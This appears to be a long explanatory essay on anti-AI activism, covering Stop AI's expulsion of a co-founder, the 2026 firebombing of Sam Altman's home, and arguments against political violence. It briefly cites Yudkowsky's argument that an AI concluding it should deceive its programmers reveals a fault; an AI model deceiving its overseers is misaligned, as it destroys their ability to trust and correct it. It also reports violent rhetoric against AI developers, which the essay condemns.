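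Local coverage was less flattering. Gazetteer SF found that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco despite growing public anger about AI. About 20 members attended the press conference on the morning of the trial, and no other news outlet responded to the group's invitation. Jenkins read the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters may endanger the public "as a means to an end". Coverage widened somewhat after the jailing, with a Democracy Now! interview from the county jail and reports as far away as Israel. Kaufmyn used part of that interview to warn that AI systems may eventually take control and kill everyone, and the rest to blame AI for surveillance, job losses, suicides, mass shootings and deaths in Gaza. Raising so many issues may attract more allies, but it makes the specific case for delaying superintelligence harder to notice.

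Studies of other movements address how much disruptive protest changes opinion, but nobody has measured the effect of this one. Leahy, a guest on the same broadcast, favors the less dramatic method of briefing lawmakers, which his organization does. He said that most of the people he talks to in Congress have not heard about the risks and are often very concerned once they do.

Kaufmyn has moved partly in the same direction. After her conviction, which she said had made her "disappointed in humans", she announced that Stop AI would shift its focus from the companies' executives to City Hall, because legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies. She hoped to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, whom she knows from his time on the board of her old college.

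## Stop AI's break with a co-founder over nonviolence

In November 2025, nine months after the blockade at OpenAI, Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, the co-founder who had used a bullhorn to invite onlookers to join the blockade. He had allegedly punched another member and said he was done with nonviolence. Kirchner then vanished, and OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors. The people who warned the police about him shared his belief that AI may soon kill everyone, so their rejection of violence needs a basis other than doubt about the danger. People in AI safety have argued for years about what that basis is.

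### The week of November 16

Kirchner, then 27, was a former electrical technician from Seattle. He met Guido Reichstadter through PauseAI, a larger group that campaigns for a pause by lawful means. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, as saying of the two men, "I kicked them out." They wanted to practice civil disobedience, and PauseAI does not let its members break the law. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 with an explicit policy of nonviolence, which Kirchner defended in public many times. Friends believed him but also found him hotheaded and dogmatic. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister.

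On October 28, 2025, Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn say that at a planning meeting on November 16, Kirchner argued with the others over the wording for a demonstration and walked out. Hall says Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault but went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion.

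Hall says Kirchner was apologetic the next morning, but exasperated by the movement's slow progress and doubtful that nonviolence was working. Hall recalls him saying that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me", according to Futurism's summary of interviews in The Atlantic. Members of Stop AI called the police, apparently without result. The group also kept Kirchner from accessing its money and expelled him. Members stayed in touch with him until Thursday evening and say they did not think he was an immediate threat or had a weapon.

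Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He and his co-defendants in the blockade case were due to speak to the press outside the courthouse at 8 a.m. He did not appear in court that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Stop AI members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked, with his phone and laptop inside and his bicycle gone. They called the police again and alerted security staff at the large AI companies. AI researcher David Krueger, who later spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, recalls in *You can't trust violence* that he also phoned the companies' security teams.

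Just before 11 a.m., San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* describes a police radio recording that names a suspect and includes an allegation that he may have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI sent its employees photographs of the man and told them to stay inside, to take off their badges when they left, and to avoid wearing the company's logo. A senior member of its security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

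### What is still uncertain

Much of this account comes from one side, as Hall is the source for both the alleged assault and the remark about nonviolence, and reporters could not reach Kirchner for his version. The arrest warrant is for missing a hearing, not for the alleged assault or threats. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", but Stop AI said the next day that it knew of no specific threat. City Journal found it unclear whether the man in the 911 call was Kirchner. It also reports that Kirchner asked for the group's money to buy a weapon, while Stop AI's own statement said only that Hall feared he might get one.

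Nobody has reported that Kirchner attacked anyone at an AI company. He was still missing in April 2026, and when Kaufmyn's trial opened in June, no one in Stop AI had seen him. Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn turned to a livestream camera that morning and asked him to get in touch. She and others in the group have worried more about his safety than about what he might do.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of the AI safety movement, wrote Techdirt's article and blames the movement's talk of imminent doom. She quotes Kirchner saying on an October 2024 podcast that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". This again is the argument from vast stakes, applied to a trespassing charge, and the argument would work equally well for a more serious crime. But Hall and Kaufmyn heard the same talk of doom and repeated much of it,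 and they called the police. A belief in extinction may well have contributed to whatever happened to Kirchner, but it cannot have been enough on its own.

Krueger has a hunch that movements turn violent mainly in response to violent oppression, and seldom because of ideology alone. He admits there are counterexamples, such as people who bombed abortion clinics because they thought they were preventing murders. That example is uncomfortably close to the AI case, since those attackers also believed they were saving innocent lives that the law did not protect.

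### The argument from self-distrust

If Hall remembers correctly, Kirchner complained that nonviolence was not working. Someone who is nonviolent only because it works has a reason to abandon nonviolence when it seems to fail. Two blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in October 2008, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" and "Ethical Injunctions", argue against taking that step. They remain the best-known moral argument in AI safety against doing harm for the greater good.

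Yudkowsky starts from an evolutionary story in which those of our ancestors who seized power often sincerely believed they would use it for the whole tribe, and then used it for themselves. If natural selection favored this pattern, a person can feel entirely unselfish while reaching the conclusions a selfish person would want. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

So a strong impression that some harmful act would be for the best is poor evidence that it would be. Random errors would also roughly cancel out over many decisions, but these mistakes consistently flatter the person who makes them, who concludes that he is the one who sees clearly and has to act. Kaufmyn said Kirchner "had the weight of the world on his shoulders". A person in that position may be right about the danger and still badly overestimate how much depends on him.

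Someone who tries to correct for the bias, for instance by demanding twice the usual benefit before doing any harm, must still use the same mind to decide how large the correction should be and whether the case meets the higher standard. Yudkowsky prefers a rule without exceptions: for the good of the tribe, do not murder even for the good of the tribe. In "Ethical Injunctions" he adds that someone who finds a convincing case for murdering an innocent person is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found an exception. Similarly, he argues that if a half-built AI concludes it should deceive its programmers, the conclusion is better evidence of a fault in the AI than of a need for deception.

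A hypothetical example shows why a firm rule against political violence can produce better results than case-by-case judgment. Suppose people seriously consider political violence on 100,000 occasions, and it would do more good than harm on 100 of them. Suppose also that they judge quite well, recognizing 90% of the justified cases and wrongly approving only 5% of the others. They will approve violence correctly 90 times and wrongly 4,995 times. Someone who has concluded that violence is justified, and who knows nothing else that sets the case apart, therefore has less than a 2% chance of being right. A firm rule would prevent all of these acts, which is better overall unless a justified act does, on average, more than about 55 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

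The conclusion depends heavily on the error rate. If people wrongly approved only 0.1% of the bad cases, there would be about 100 mistakes for every 90 successes, and the rule would be much harder to defend. Nobody has measured these rates. Yudkowsky relies on history and on a speculative evolutionary story, though ordinary overconfidence would produce similar errors even if that story is wrong. The unilateralist's curse makes errors more likely, because among the people who consider an attack, the one who goes ahead will often be the one who has misjudged it most.

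The idea is older than the AI safety movement. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore accepted that generally useful rules have exceptions, but thought that individuals could never be sure enough that they had found one to justify breaking the rule.

This position differs from a belief in side constraints. Yudkowsky does not think that killing one person to save five is wrong in itself, and he would accept it from an AI that lacked the human bias. When philosophers ask what someone should do if a murder would *certainly* save five lives, Yudkowsky suggests answering that no human can be in that state of certainty, though he concedes that this is something of a dodge. Robert Nozick, who introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), answers more directly that each person has only one life to live, and nobody may use that person as a mere tool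 for the benefit of others.

Both views rule out the same attack, but self-distrust does so only while a person remains convinced that they are unreliable. That conviction is hard to keep for someone who has just watched several frightening predictions about AI come true. A person who believes in a side constraint has no permission to kill even if they are right about everything.

### When extinction is at stake

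The most serious objection to Yudkowsky's rule is that it should not apply in the very situation AI safety advocates think they are in. If a rule is good because of its results, someone who can see that breaking it would have better results has no reason to keep it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called keeping it anyway "rule worship". In the example above, the rule stops being worthwhile once a justified act does more than about 55 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, and saving 8 billion people does far more than 55 times as much good as killing one person does harm.

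People accept some exceptions to nonviolence. In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry *Hydro* to keep its cargo of heavy water from Germany's nuclear program, knowing that civilians would be on board. Fourteen Norwegians died, and Norway honors the saboteurs as heroes. But they acted in wartime with approval from London, and no AI activist is in that position. The case also supports the worry that forecasts used to justify violence can be wrong, since Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb.

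Comparing 8 billion lives with one leaves out most of the possible harm. A killing could raise the chance of extinction as well as lower it, like the attack in the earlier example that discredits a law. Once extinction counts as a harm the killing might cause as well as one it might prevent, the ratio of 55 is very hard to reach.

An exception for preventing extinction would also leave almost nothing of the rule, because nearly everyone tempted to attack an AI company to slow AI down believes that humanity is at stake. A ban on bank robbery could survive the same exception, because few bank robbers can claim to be preventing extinction.

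Renouncing violence only until one's estimate of the risk from AI reaches some threshold would also do harm before anybody committed a crime. AI companies hire people who think AI could kill everyone, and government officials meet with them. Companies couldn't safely hire these people, and officials couldn't safely meet them, if they were known to hold that position, especially as many of their estimates are already high.

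These replies do not rule out a real exception. Someone who keeps the rule accepts that in some conceivable case it would let a preventable disaster happen, but expects to be unable to tell that case from the many false ones. Side constraints have a similar problem. Nozick left open whether they still apply when breaking them would prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and many later philosophers think a constraint stops applying above some very high threshold of harm. But anyone who relies on this exception has to know that the act would avert the catastrophe, and the argument from self-distrust applies to that belief too.

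### Naive consequentialism after FTX

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, has paid for much of the research on AI safety. One of its largest donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he had called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that view.

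Bankman-Fried had been open about how far he would take this kind of reasoning. In a podcast interview eight months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, with some caveats, and keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, but the world has about a one in 840 chance of surviving ten rounds.

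After the collapse, effective altruists wrote a great deal about naive consequentialism, which means acting on a quick estimate of an act's direct results without allowing for indirect effects or one's own bias. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that ends justify means. He pointed to his book *What We Owe the Future*, published that summer, where he had written that naive calculations in favor of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. The first claim is close to Yudkowsky's, and the second is a side constraint.

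The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell distinguished naive from "prudent" utilitarians. A prudent utilitarian has the same goal but treats an apparently good case for fraud or violence as a sign of miscalculation, because such arguments have such a bad record. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and consequentialist, argued that a general policy against fraud has better results than judging each fraud on its merits, and that the movement had to condemn without qualification any fraud committed on its behalf. Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the movement's largest funder, had warned that maximizing any one thing is perilous because it means giving up everything else for it. He thought that most effective altruists avoided this danger by not taking the idea too literally.

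A skeptic could find it a little convenient that a movement that had taught people to follow expected value was now telling them to distrust the calculation whenever it led to a shocking conclusion. A reasonable defense is that a donor who miscalculates and gives to the second-best charity does little damage and can correct the mistake next year, whereas nobody can undo a killing. It is also unclear how much philosophy had to do with FTX, since plenty of people commit fraud without any theory of ethics.

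The collapse showed that when one member of a movement makes an exception, others bear the consequences. Customers lost access to their savings, charities lost promised grants, and effective altruism lost much of its reputation, although hardly anyone in the movement had known what was going on. Toby Ord, another of its founders, had written in *The Precipice* (2020) that a single person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause.

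### The Zizians

Articles about Kirchner often mention the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. Futurism describes them as a cult that came to fear AI could end humanity and has been implicated in several murders. Both parts of that description have some basis, but the connection between the murders and the group's fear of AI is weak.

Several members came to the San Francisco Bay Area through the rationalist community, the circle of people around Yudkowsky's writings, where fear of AI is common. Ziz wrote about the danger from AI, animal rights, and an unusual theory of decision-making under which one should never give in to a threat. The people who died include a California landlord who had a rent dispute with members of the group, the parents of one member, and a Border Patrol agent shot during a traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors have charged several people over some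 of these deaths. None of the victims worked on AI, and prosecutors have not presented the killings as attempts to slow it. If the allegations are true, the case is a warning about small groups that argue themselves out of ordinary morality, not about violence meant to delay AI.

### How Stop AI and PauseAI define violence

Stop AI and PauseAI both forbid violence and count property damage as violence, but they differ on other illegal acts. Stop AI, which calls itself "a non-violent civil resistance organization", uses blockades and trespass. Its members drew on the political scientist Gene Sharp's catalog of nonviolent tactics, which includes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. PauseAI forbids all illegal acts, so it has less need to decide which of them are violent.

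Krueger gives several reasons for counting attacks on property as violence. Many people already use the word that way, and a movement they see as violent will not win them back by arguing over definitions. Attacks on property can also escalate, since owners may use force to defend it, and they can injure people, as arson easily does. He counts only acts that use force, so graffiti would not qualify. By that test, chaining a door is not violent, although PauseAI US objected to Stop AI's blockades partly because they obstructed the way out of the building.

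Protesters at PauseAI demonstrations accept its *Protesters Code of Conduct*, promising to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law, and report anyone who breaks the code. They also promise "action over doom", meaning that they will talk about solutions rather than despair. PauseAI US organizers also check signs in advance and sometimes reject them for showing blood, ban figurative language that someone could take as a threat, and assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear.

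Stop AI was slower to police its language. In September 2024, according to Techdirt, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated developers in proportion to the danger they create, "many would have a bullet put through their head". He did not call on anyone to do it, but PauseAI US's rules exist to prevent such statements. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, and it now treats talk of violence on its forum as grounds for a ban.

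The groups' reasons for rejecting violence matter as much as their definitions of it. PauseAI's protest code argues from results, describing violence as the quickest way to "undermine our message and jeopardize our cause". Krueger's post also argues mostly from results. He expects violence to discredit the movement, justify crackdowns, and hand AI policy to security agencies. These arguments would give no reason to refrain to a member who became convinced that violence would not have these effects. PauseAI takes a firmer position in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, where it writes that acts of violence work against its aims "but more to the point, they are morally wrong". That is much closer to a side constraint, and it would still apply to a member who had lost faith in peaceful protest.

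PauseAI also has a more formal procedure for handling members whose behavior raises concern. Its *Code of Conduct* allows responses ranging from an informal conversation to warnings, suspension, a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. Under its *Safeguarding Protocol*, one designated person receives reports, assesses any immediate risk, keeps a written record and decides whether to call the police. That person can share information without the consent of those involved if there is a risk of serious harm. Members don't have to be certain before they report a concern, and the signs they should watch for include sudden changes in someone's behavior.

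Stop AI had to do most of this within five days in November 2025, and it did the main things. It cut off the money, expelled Kirchner, called the police twice, warned the companies and published his name. It warned the companies only on Friday, four days after the alleged remark about nonviolence. That looks late in hindsight but is understandable if his friends thought the crisis had passed. Stop AI's public statement was less well judged. It ended with an appeal to Kirchner that included the group's slogan, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people had feared for their safety.

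PauseAI's protocol might not have handled the case any better. It is mainly meant to protect participants from abuse. The designated person may inform the police, but the protocol doesn't provide for warning the possible target of an attack, which Stop AI and Krueger both did. It also requires an independent route for complaints about senior leaders, but lists the contact as "to be confirmed". Kirchner's colleagues would have needed that route because he was a co-founder.

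Even the strictest rule for members doesn't bind people who leave. PauseAI argues in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Kirchner did have a community that urged restraint, and Hall and the others noticed the change in him and could warn people because they knew him well. Expelling him was hard to avoid after the alleged assault, but it also cut him off from the people best placed to talk him down. PauseAI had even less influence over the man police arrested in April 2026 for the firebombing at Altman's home, because he had only posted in its public chat.

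## The firebombing of Sam Altman's home and what followed

At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at two neighboring houses that Sam Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Less than two hours later a man tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston area. Prosecutors say he traveled from Texas to kill Altman. If they are right, this seems to be the first attempt on anyone's life out of fear that AI will cause human extinction. Moreno-Gama denies the charges, and no court has convicted him.

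### The evidence and the charges

The fullest public account is a sworn affidavit by an FBI agent, Alexis Villalobos, in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). Such an affidavit gives only the government's side and only has to convince a judge that there are grounds for an arrest. Villalobos identifies Moreno-Gama from surveillance video at both places. She writes that at OpenAI he hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

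Officers found incendiary devices and a three-part document on Moreno-Gama, who Villalobos believes wrote it. The first part, "Your Last Warning", gives his name and states that he "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. It also lists the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discusses "our impending extinction". The third is a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should treat his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself. A similar version of the document was apparently emailed that day to people at Moreno-Gama's former college.

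The writer explains that since he is going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". His plan therefore depended on imitators. One death would do little to delay AI if other people could take over the work, and he seems to have hoped that a series of attacks would do more. But a plan that relies on many people each deciding alone is especially vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse.

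Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama on April 13 with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The "firearm" seems to be the firebomb, since the statute Villalobos cites counts incendiary devices as firearms. The first charge carries five to 20 years in prison and the second up to 10, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI* (2026). Craig Missakian, the United States Attorney in San Francisco, said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

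The state's case is larger, with eleven charges listed in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). Eight concern the house, including the two attempted murder counts, and three concern OpenAI's headquarters, including attempted arson of an occupied building. Prosecutors allege that the defendant brought a gun, a knife and a list of targets from Texas. Newsday (2026) reported that the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life and that officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

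His lawyers think the charges are far too severe. "This case is a property crime at best," the public defender Diamond Ward told reporters after the first hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). But attempted murder does not require an injury. Under California law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to kill and took a direct step toward doing so. The document is important evidence of intent if he wrote it and meant it. The defense can respond with evidence that a mental disorder kept him from forming that intent.

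### Illness, planning and the state of the case

Ward says the young man attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record before his mental health declined. She says he sought treatment for problems including psychosis, began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026 and received more than one diagnosis. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins saw no evidence of mental illness. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* quotes her describing "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be".

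Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. At a bail hearing soon afterward, Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan said he had planned the attack for weeks and that it was "frankly luck" that nobody was hurt. She complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public. He called it "extraordinary" to attack a home with a firebomb, "no matter how incompetently", according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Another defense lawyer, Nuha Abusamra, asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were not a billionaire. Trevisan called the suggestion of favoritism offensive and untrue.

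A person can be psychotic and still plan for weeks, so the two accounts of his state of mind conflict less than they seem to. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion, in which a California judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said that the defense was not seeking diversion for now and that the defendant had been in acute psychosis during the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, when a court will decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. News organizations have reported no verdict in either the state or federal case.

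Kaufmyn's lawyers wanted to tell a jury about the danger from AI, but Moreno-Gama's have talked about illness instead. A necessity defense would be close to hopeless for him, because even a judge who accepted everything in the document about extinction would find that Moreno-Gama had lawful alternatives and had endangered whoever was in the house.

### His contact with PauseAI and Stop AI

Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist" after the arrest. In its statement on the attack, PauseAI replied that he had joined its public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. He had no role in the group and took part in no campaigns or events. Moderators had warned him about one message they flagged as ambiguous, though none of the 34 explicitly called for violence. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the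 group normally does with banned users, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

One message, from December 3, 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." People use similar language before a petition drive, though it sounds ominous now. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that the server was separate from her organization's channels and that she had no reason to think he had much to do with the movement.

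His contact with Stop AI was even briefer. By the group's account, he joined its public forum some months before the attack, introduced himself, and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, in line with the rule Stop AI had adopted, and he stopped posting. That answer is hard to fault, but it meant that nobody in the group learned what he had wanted to say. Most people who ask this question will be harmless, but a moderator could ask them privately why they want to know.

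Both groups condemned the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with it. She thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because such work gives people "something other than violence to do".

### Two shootings with different or unknown motives

Days after the firebombing, a passenger in a vehicle appeared to fire a gun toward Altman's property. The incident raised fears of copycats, but its motive is unclear. The choice of the same house does not show that the shooter shared the firebomber's beliefs or had any view about AI.

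An Indianapolis city councilman said that someone had fired 13 rounds at his home and left a note reading "no data centers". He had supported a developer's request to rezone land for a data center. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* dated the shooting to the same week as the firebombing. If the note is genuine, the motive was opposition to a local building project rather than fear of superintelligence.

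Only the firebombing has a documented connection to fear of extinction, though a count of "anti-AI violence" would include all three attacks because they all relate to AI or the people who build it. On April 14, Axios reported no clear trend of AI-related violence. By July, violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to security incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). Those threats probably have mixed motives too.

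### What opponents of violence had predicted

People in AI safety had already written down what they thought an attack would do. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, was online by March 17, 2026, more than three weeks before the firebombing. It gives eighteen reasons why violence against AI developers would increase the risk of extinction. A commenter objected that people who favor terrorism are unlikely to come forward and correct such a list. The author agreed, and admitted to leaving out the best case for violence for fear that someone would quote it out of context. It is therefore useful to compare the essay's predictions with later events, although a failed attack on one man is only a weak test of predictions about violence in general.

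**Stigma.** The author expected that one violent act would probably brand the whole movement as extremist permanently. Hostile commentary quickly followed the attack. Elmore was traveling to Washington at the time for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, people asked her about a man she had never heard of. She said that critics had "really smeared" her group. Another commenter on the essay had argued that any violence would come from a separate faction, and that radical environmentalists had done little harm to mainstream climate activism. Moreno-Gama was separate from PauseAI, but critics still connected him with it because of his 34 chat messages.

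Lasting damage to support for slowing AI is harder to find. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence five months after the attack, nonprofits sued the leading companies in November, and most Americans still told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. Support might have grown faster without the attack, but public opinion was also responding to AI products, electricity bills and fears about jobs. Nobody can separate the attack's effect from these other influences without a comparable country where it didn't happen.

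**Securitization.** The response does not appear to be securitization in the strict sense, which would mean that security agencies had taken over decisions about AI policy. The ban on superintelligence went to Congress as an ordinary bill, and the nonprofits' suit went to an ordinary court. Villalobos investigates domestic terrorism, and Missakian raised the possibility of a terrorism case within three days, but police and prosecutors investigate any firebombing. The FBI's acting chief in San Francisco also promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders".

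Private security has changed more visibly. AI companies have added protection for their executives, and in September 2026 press reports described a system that Anthropic was building to track anti-AI activism. The essay's author had predicted that violence would provide a justification for surveillance of the movement, and these reports are probably the closest match to any of the predictions. A system that detects threats protects employees who have done nothing to deserve them, but if it also keeps records on lawful protesters, it could scare off the people PauseAI wants to recruit. The firebombing may have encouraged the project, but companies already had reasons to build such a system, including the threats that led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025.

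The author thought politicians would cancel meetings and hearings to avoid a movement linked with violence, and that China's government would break off contact with it. American legislators clearly kept working with people who want a halt, since some of them wrote a bill that goes further than most earlier proposals. Nothing public suggests that the attack affected relations with China, but outsiders would not know if it had made a Chinese official less willing to answer an email from an AI safety group.

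**Distrust of worried employees.** The essay predicted that AI companies would come to see staff who raise safety concerns as possible security threats, and would keep people sympathetic to those concerns away from their leaders. This could be the most serious of the harms, because employees are often the first to see that a model is dangerous. The public record suggests that at least some employees still feel able to speak. Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, openly endorsed the superintelligence ban in September. But people who feel safe enough to sign an endorsement are a poor sample, because the record would not include anyone who has decided since April to keep quiet.

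There is no sign that the attack slowed AI development. It burned a gate and frightened some people, and OpenAI carried on with its research. The short delay in November was at Anthropic, and Amodei attributed it to the need for better security and alignment. The essay also predicted that frightened executives would speed up to reach safety through superior technology, but there is no evidence of that either. Altman's public response was conciliatory. He posted a photograph of his family in the hope of discouraging another attack, accepted that much criticism of AI was valid, and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

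Even a successful attack would probably have done little to slow OpenAI, judging by what happened after its board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board brought him back in less than a week. The dispute was over who would lead the research and where, and hardly anyone expected the research to end. A murder would differ in many ways from a firing, but it would leave the same engineers, investors and competitors in place.

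So the attack brought no visible benefit, and it did less visible harm to the AI safety movement than the essay had warned. That slightly weakens a case against violence that rests entirely on backlash. It would still be wrong to conclude from 2026 that the backlash is bearable, since nobody died in this attack and a killing could easily have a much larger effect. The essay's last argument is more robust. It is aimed at people who think that the world is almost certainly lost and that they therefore have nothing to lose. Raising the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% halves the chance of survival and, with 8 billion people alive, adds 80 million expected deaths.

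### Whether warnings of extinction imply violence

People began arguing over blame within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Former White House AI policy adviser Dean Ball, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and commentator Jordan Shatal argued in different ways that warnings of extinction imply or invite violence. If the warnings imply violence, anyone who really believes them ought to approve of attacking AI companies. The claim that they invite violence is weaker, since it means only that some listeners will attack, even if the warnings don't justify it.

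The first charge is old. In *You can't trust violence*, Krueger complains that people occasionally tell him he would be bombing AI companies if he really thought AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answer that believing AI will kill everyone does not commit a person to violence unless they also believe that violence would prevent it, and Yudkowsky thinks it could not. Many people also hold that murder is wrong even when it would work. Doctors who study tobacco believe that it kills several million people a year, and nobody calls them insincere for not attacking cigarette executives.

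Still, the inference comes naturally to some people. *Taking political violence seriously*, another LessWrong post, begins with a friend who insisted that superintelligence must be impossible, because he felt that if he believed anyone could build it, he would want to kill the people trying. Denying the possibility kept him peaceful but made him a poor judge of the evidence. The post argues that AI safety advocates underestimate the inference's appeal, and that they explain why a lone attack would be useless but not why a larger, coordinated campaign would fail as well.

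A person who accepts the taunt that true believers would be violent can prove their sincerity only by hurting someone. The document that police found on Moreno-Gama gives almost exactly this reason for acting. There is no evidence that he had heard the taunt, and he could have reached the idea alone. But critics who want less violence still have a good reason to stop repeating it, and activists have the same reason not to accuse their more cautious colleagues of not really believing in the danger.

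### Whether warnings invite violence

The charge that talk of doom causes violence is more serious, because it can be true even if the argument from doom to violence is bad. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had already blamed such talk for Kirchner's disappearance, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" without any explicit call for violence. In her view, the lockdown at OpenAI had been a clear warning. She also pointed to *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how soon extinction might come, though Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence. Some extremism researchers agree that apocalyptic language can make violence seem urgent and excusable.

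Moreno-Gama's message about midnight resembles the film's title. That is weak evidence of influence, because scientists have used a clock near midnight as a symbol of catastrophe since 1947. The document, which has a whole part on extinction, is a better reason to take Weiss-Blatt seriously. If Moreno-Gama wrote it, he had clearly absorbed the warnings from somewhere.

How much the warnings caused the attack depends partly on a question the court has not settled. If Jenkins is right, a sane man followed an argument to a terrible conclusion, and better arguments against violence might have changed his mind. If Ward is right, he was in acute psychosis. Delusions often take their subject from whatever the culture is anxious about, so without the warnings he might have attacked someone else for another reason, or harmed no one. As in Kirchner's case, the warnings cannot have been enough on their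 own, but they could still have slightly increased a very small risk.

Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and PauseAI reply that people should not withhold a true warning because of what an unstable person might do after hearing it. PauseAI says that trying to discredit advocates over a lone individual's act is "as opportunistic as it is wrong". Krueger sees a "ridiculous double standard" in blaming people who raise awareness of AI risk for someone else's violence. AI company leaders have themselves given some of the best-known warnings. A rule against frightening forecasts would also have to apply to Altman, whose phrase "lights out for all of us" is as apocalyptic as most of what his critics say.

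The reply works only if the warning is honest. People who think there is a 10% chance of extinction ought to be able to say so, including to a large audience, but they have no excuse for saying 99% to get attention or for naming a date they do not believe in. Critics like Andreessen think the danger is imaginary, so they see only harm in the warnings, and much of this dispute is the old disagreement about the risk.

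The warnings have a stronger defense in ordinary principles than in a count of the lives they might save. Adults are responsible for the crimes they choose to commit, and people facing a danger are entitled to hear about it. A count of lives would also favor the warnings. With 8 billion people alive, a campaign that lowers the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point saves 80,000 expected lives, far more than any lone attacker is likely to kill. But the same calculation would excuse lies and incitement just as well as honest speech, and it has the same form as the argument for the firebombing, which also justified an act by the vast stakes.

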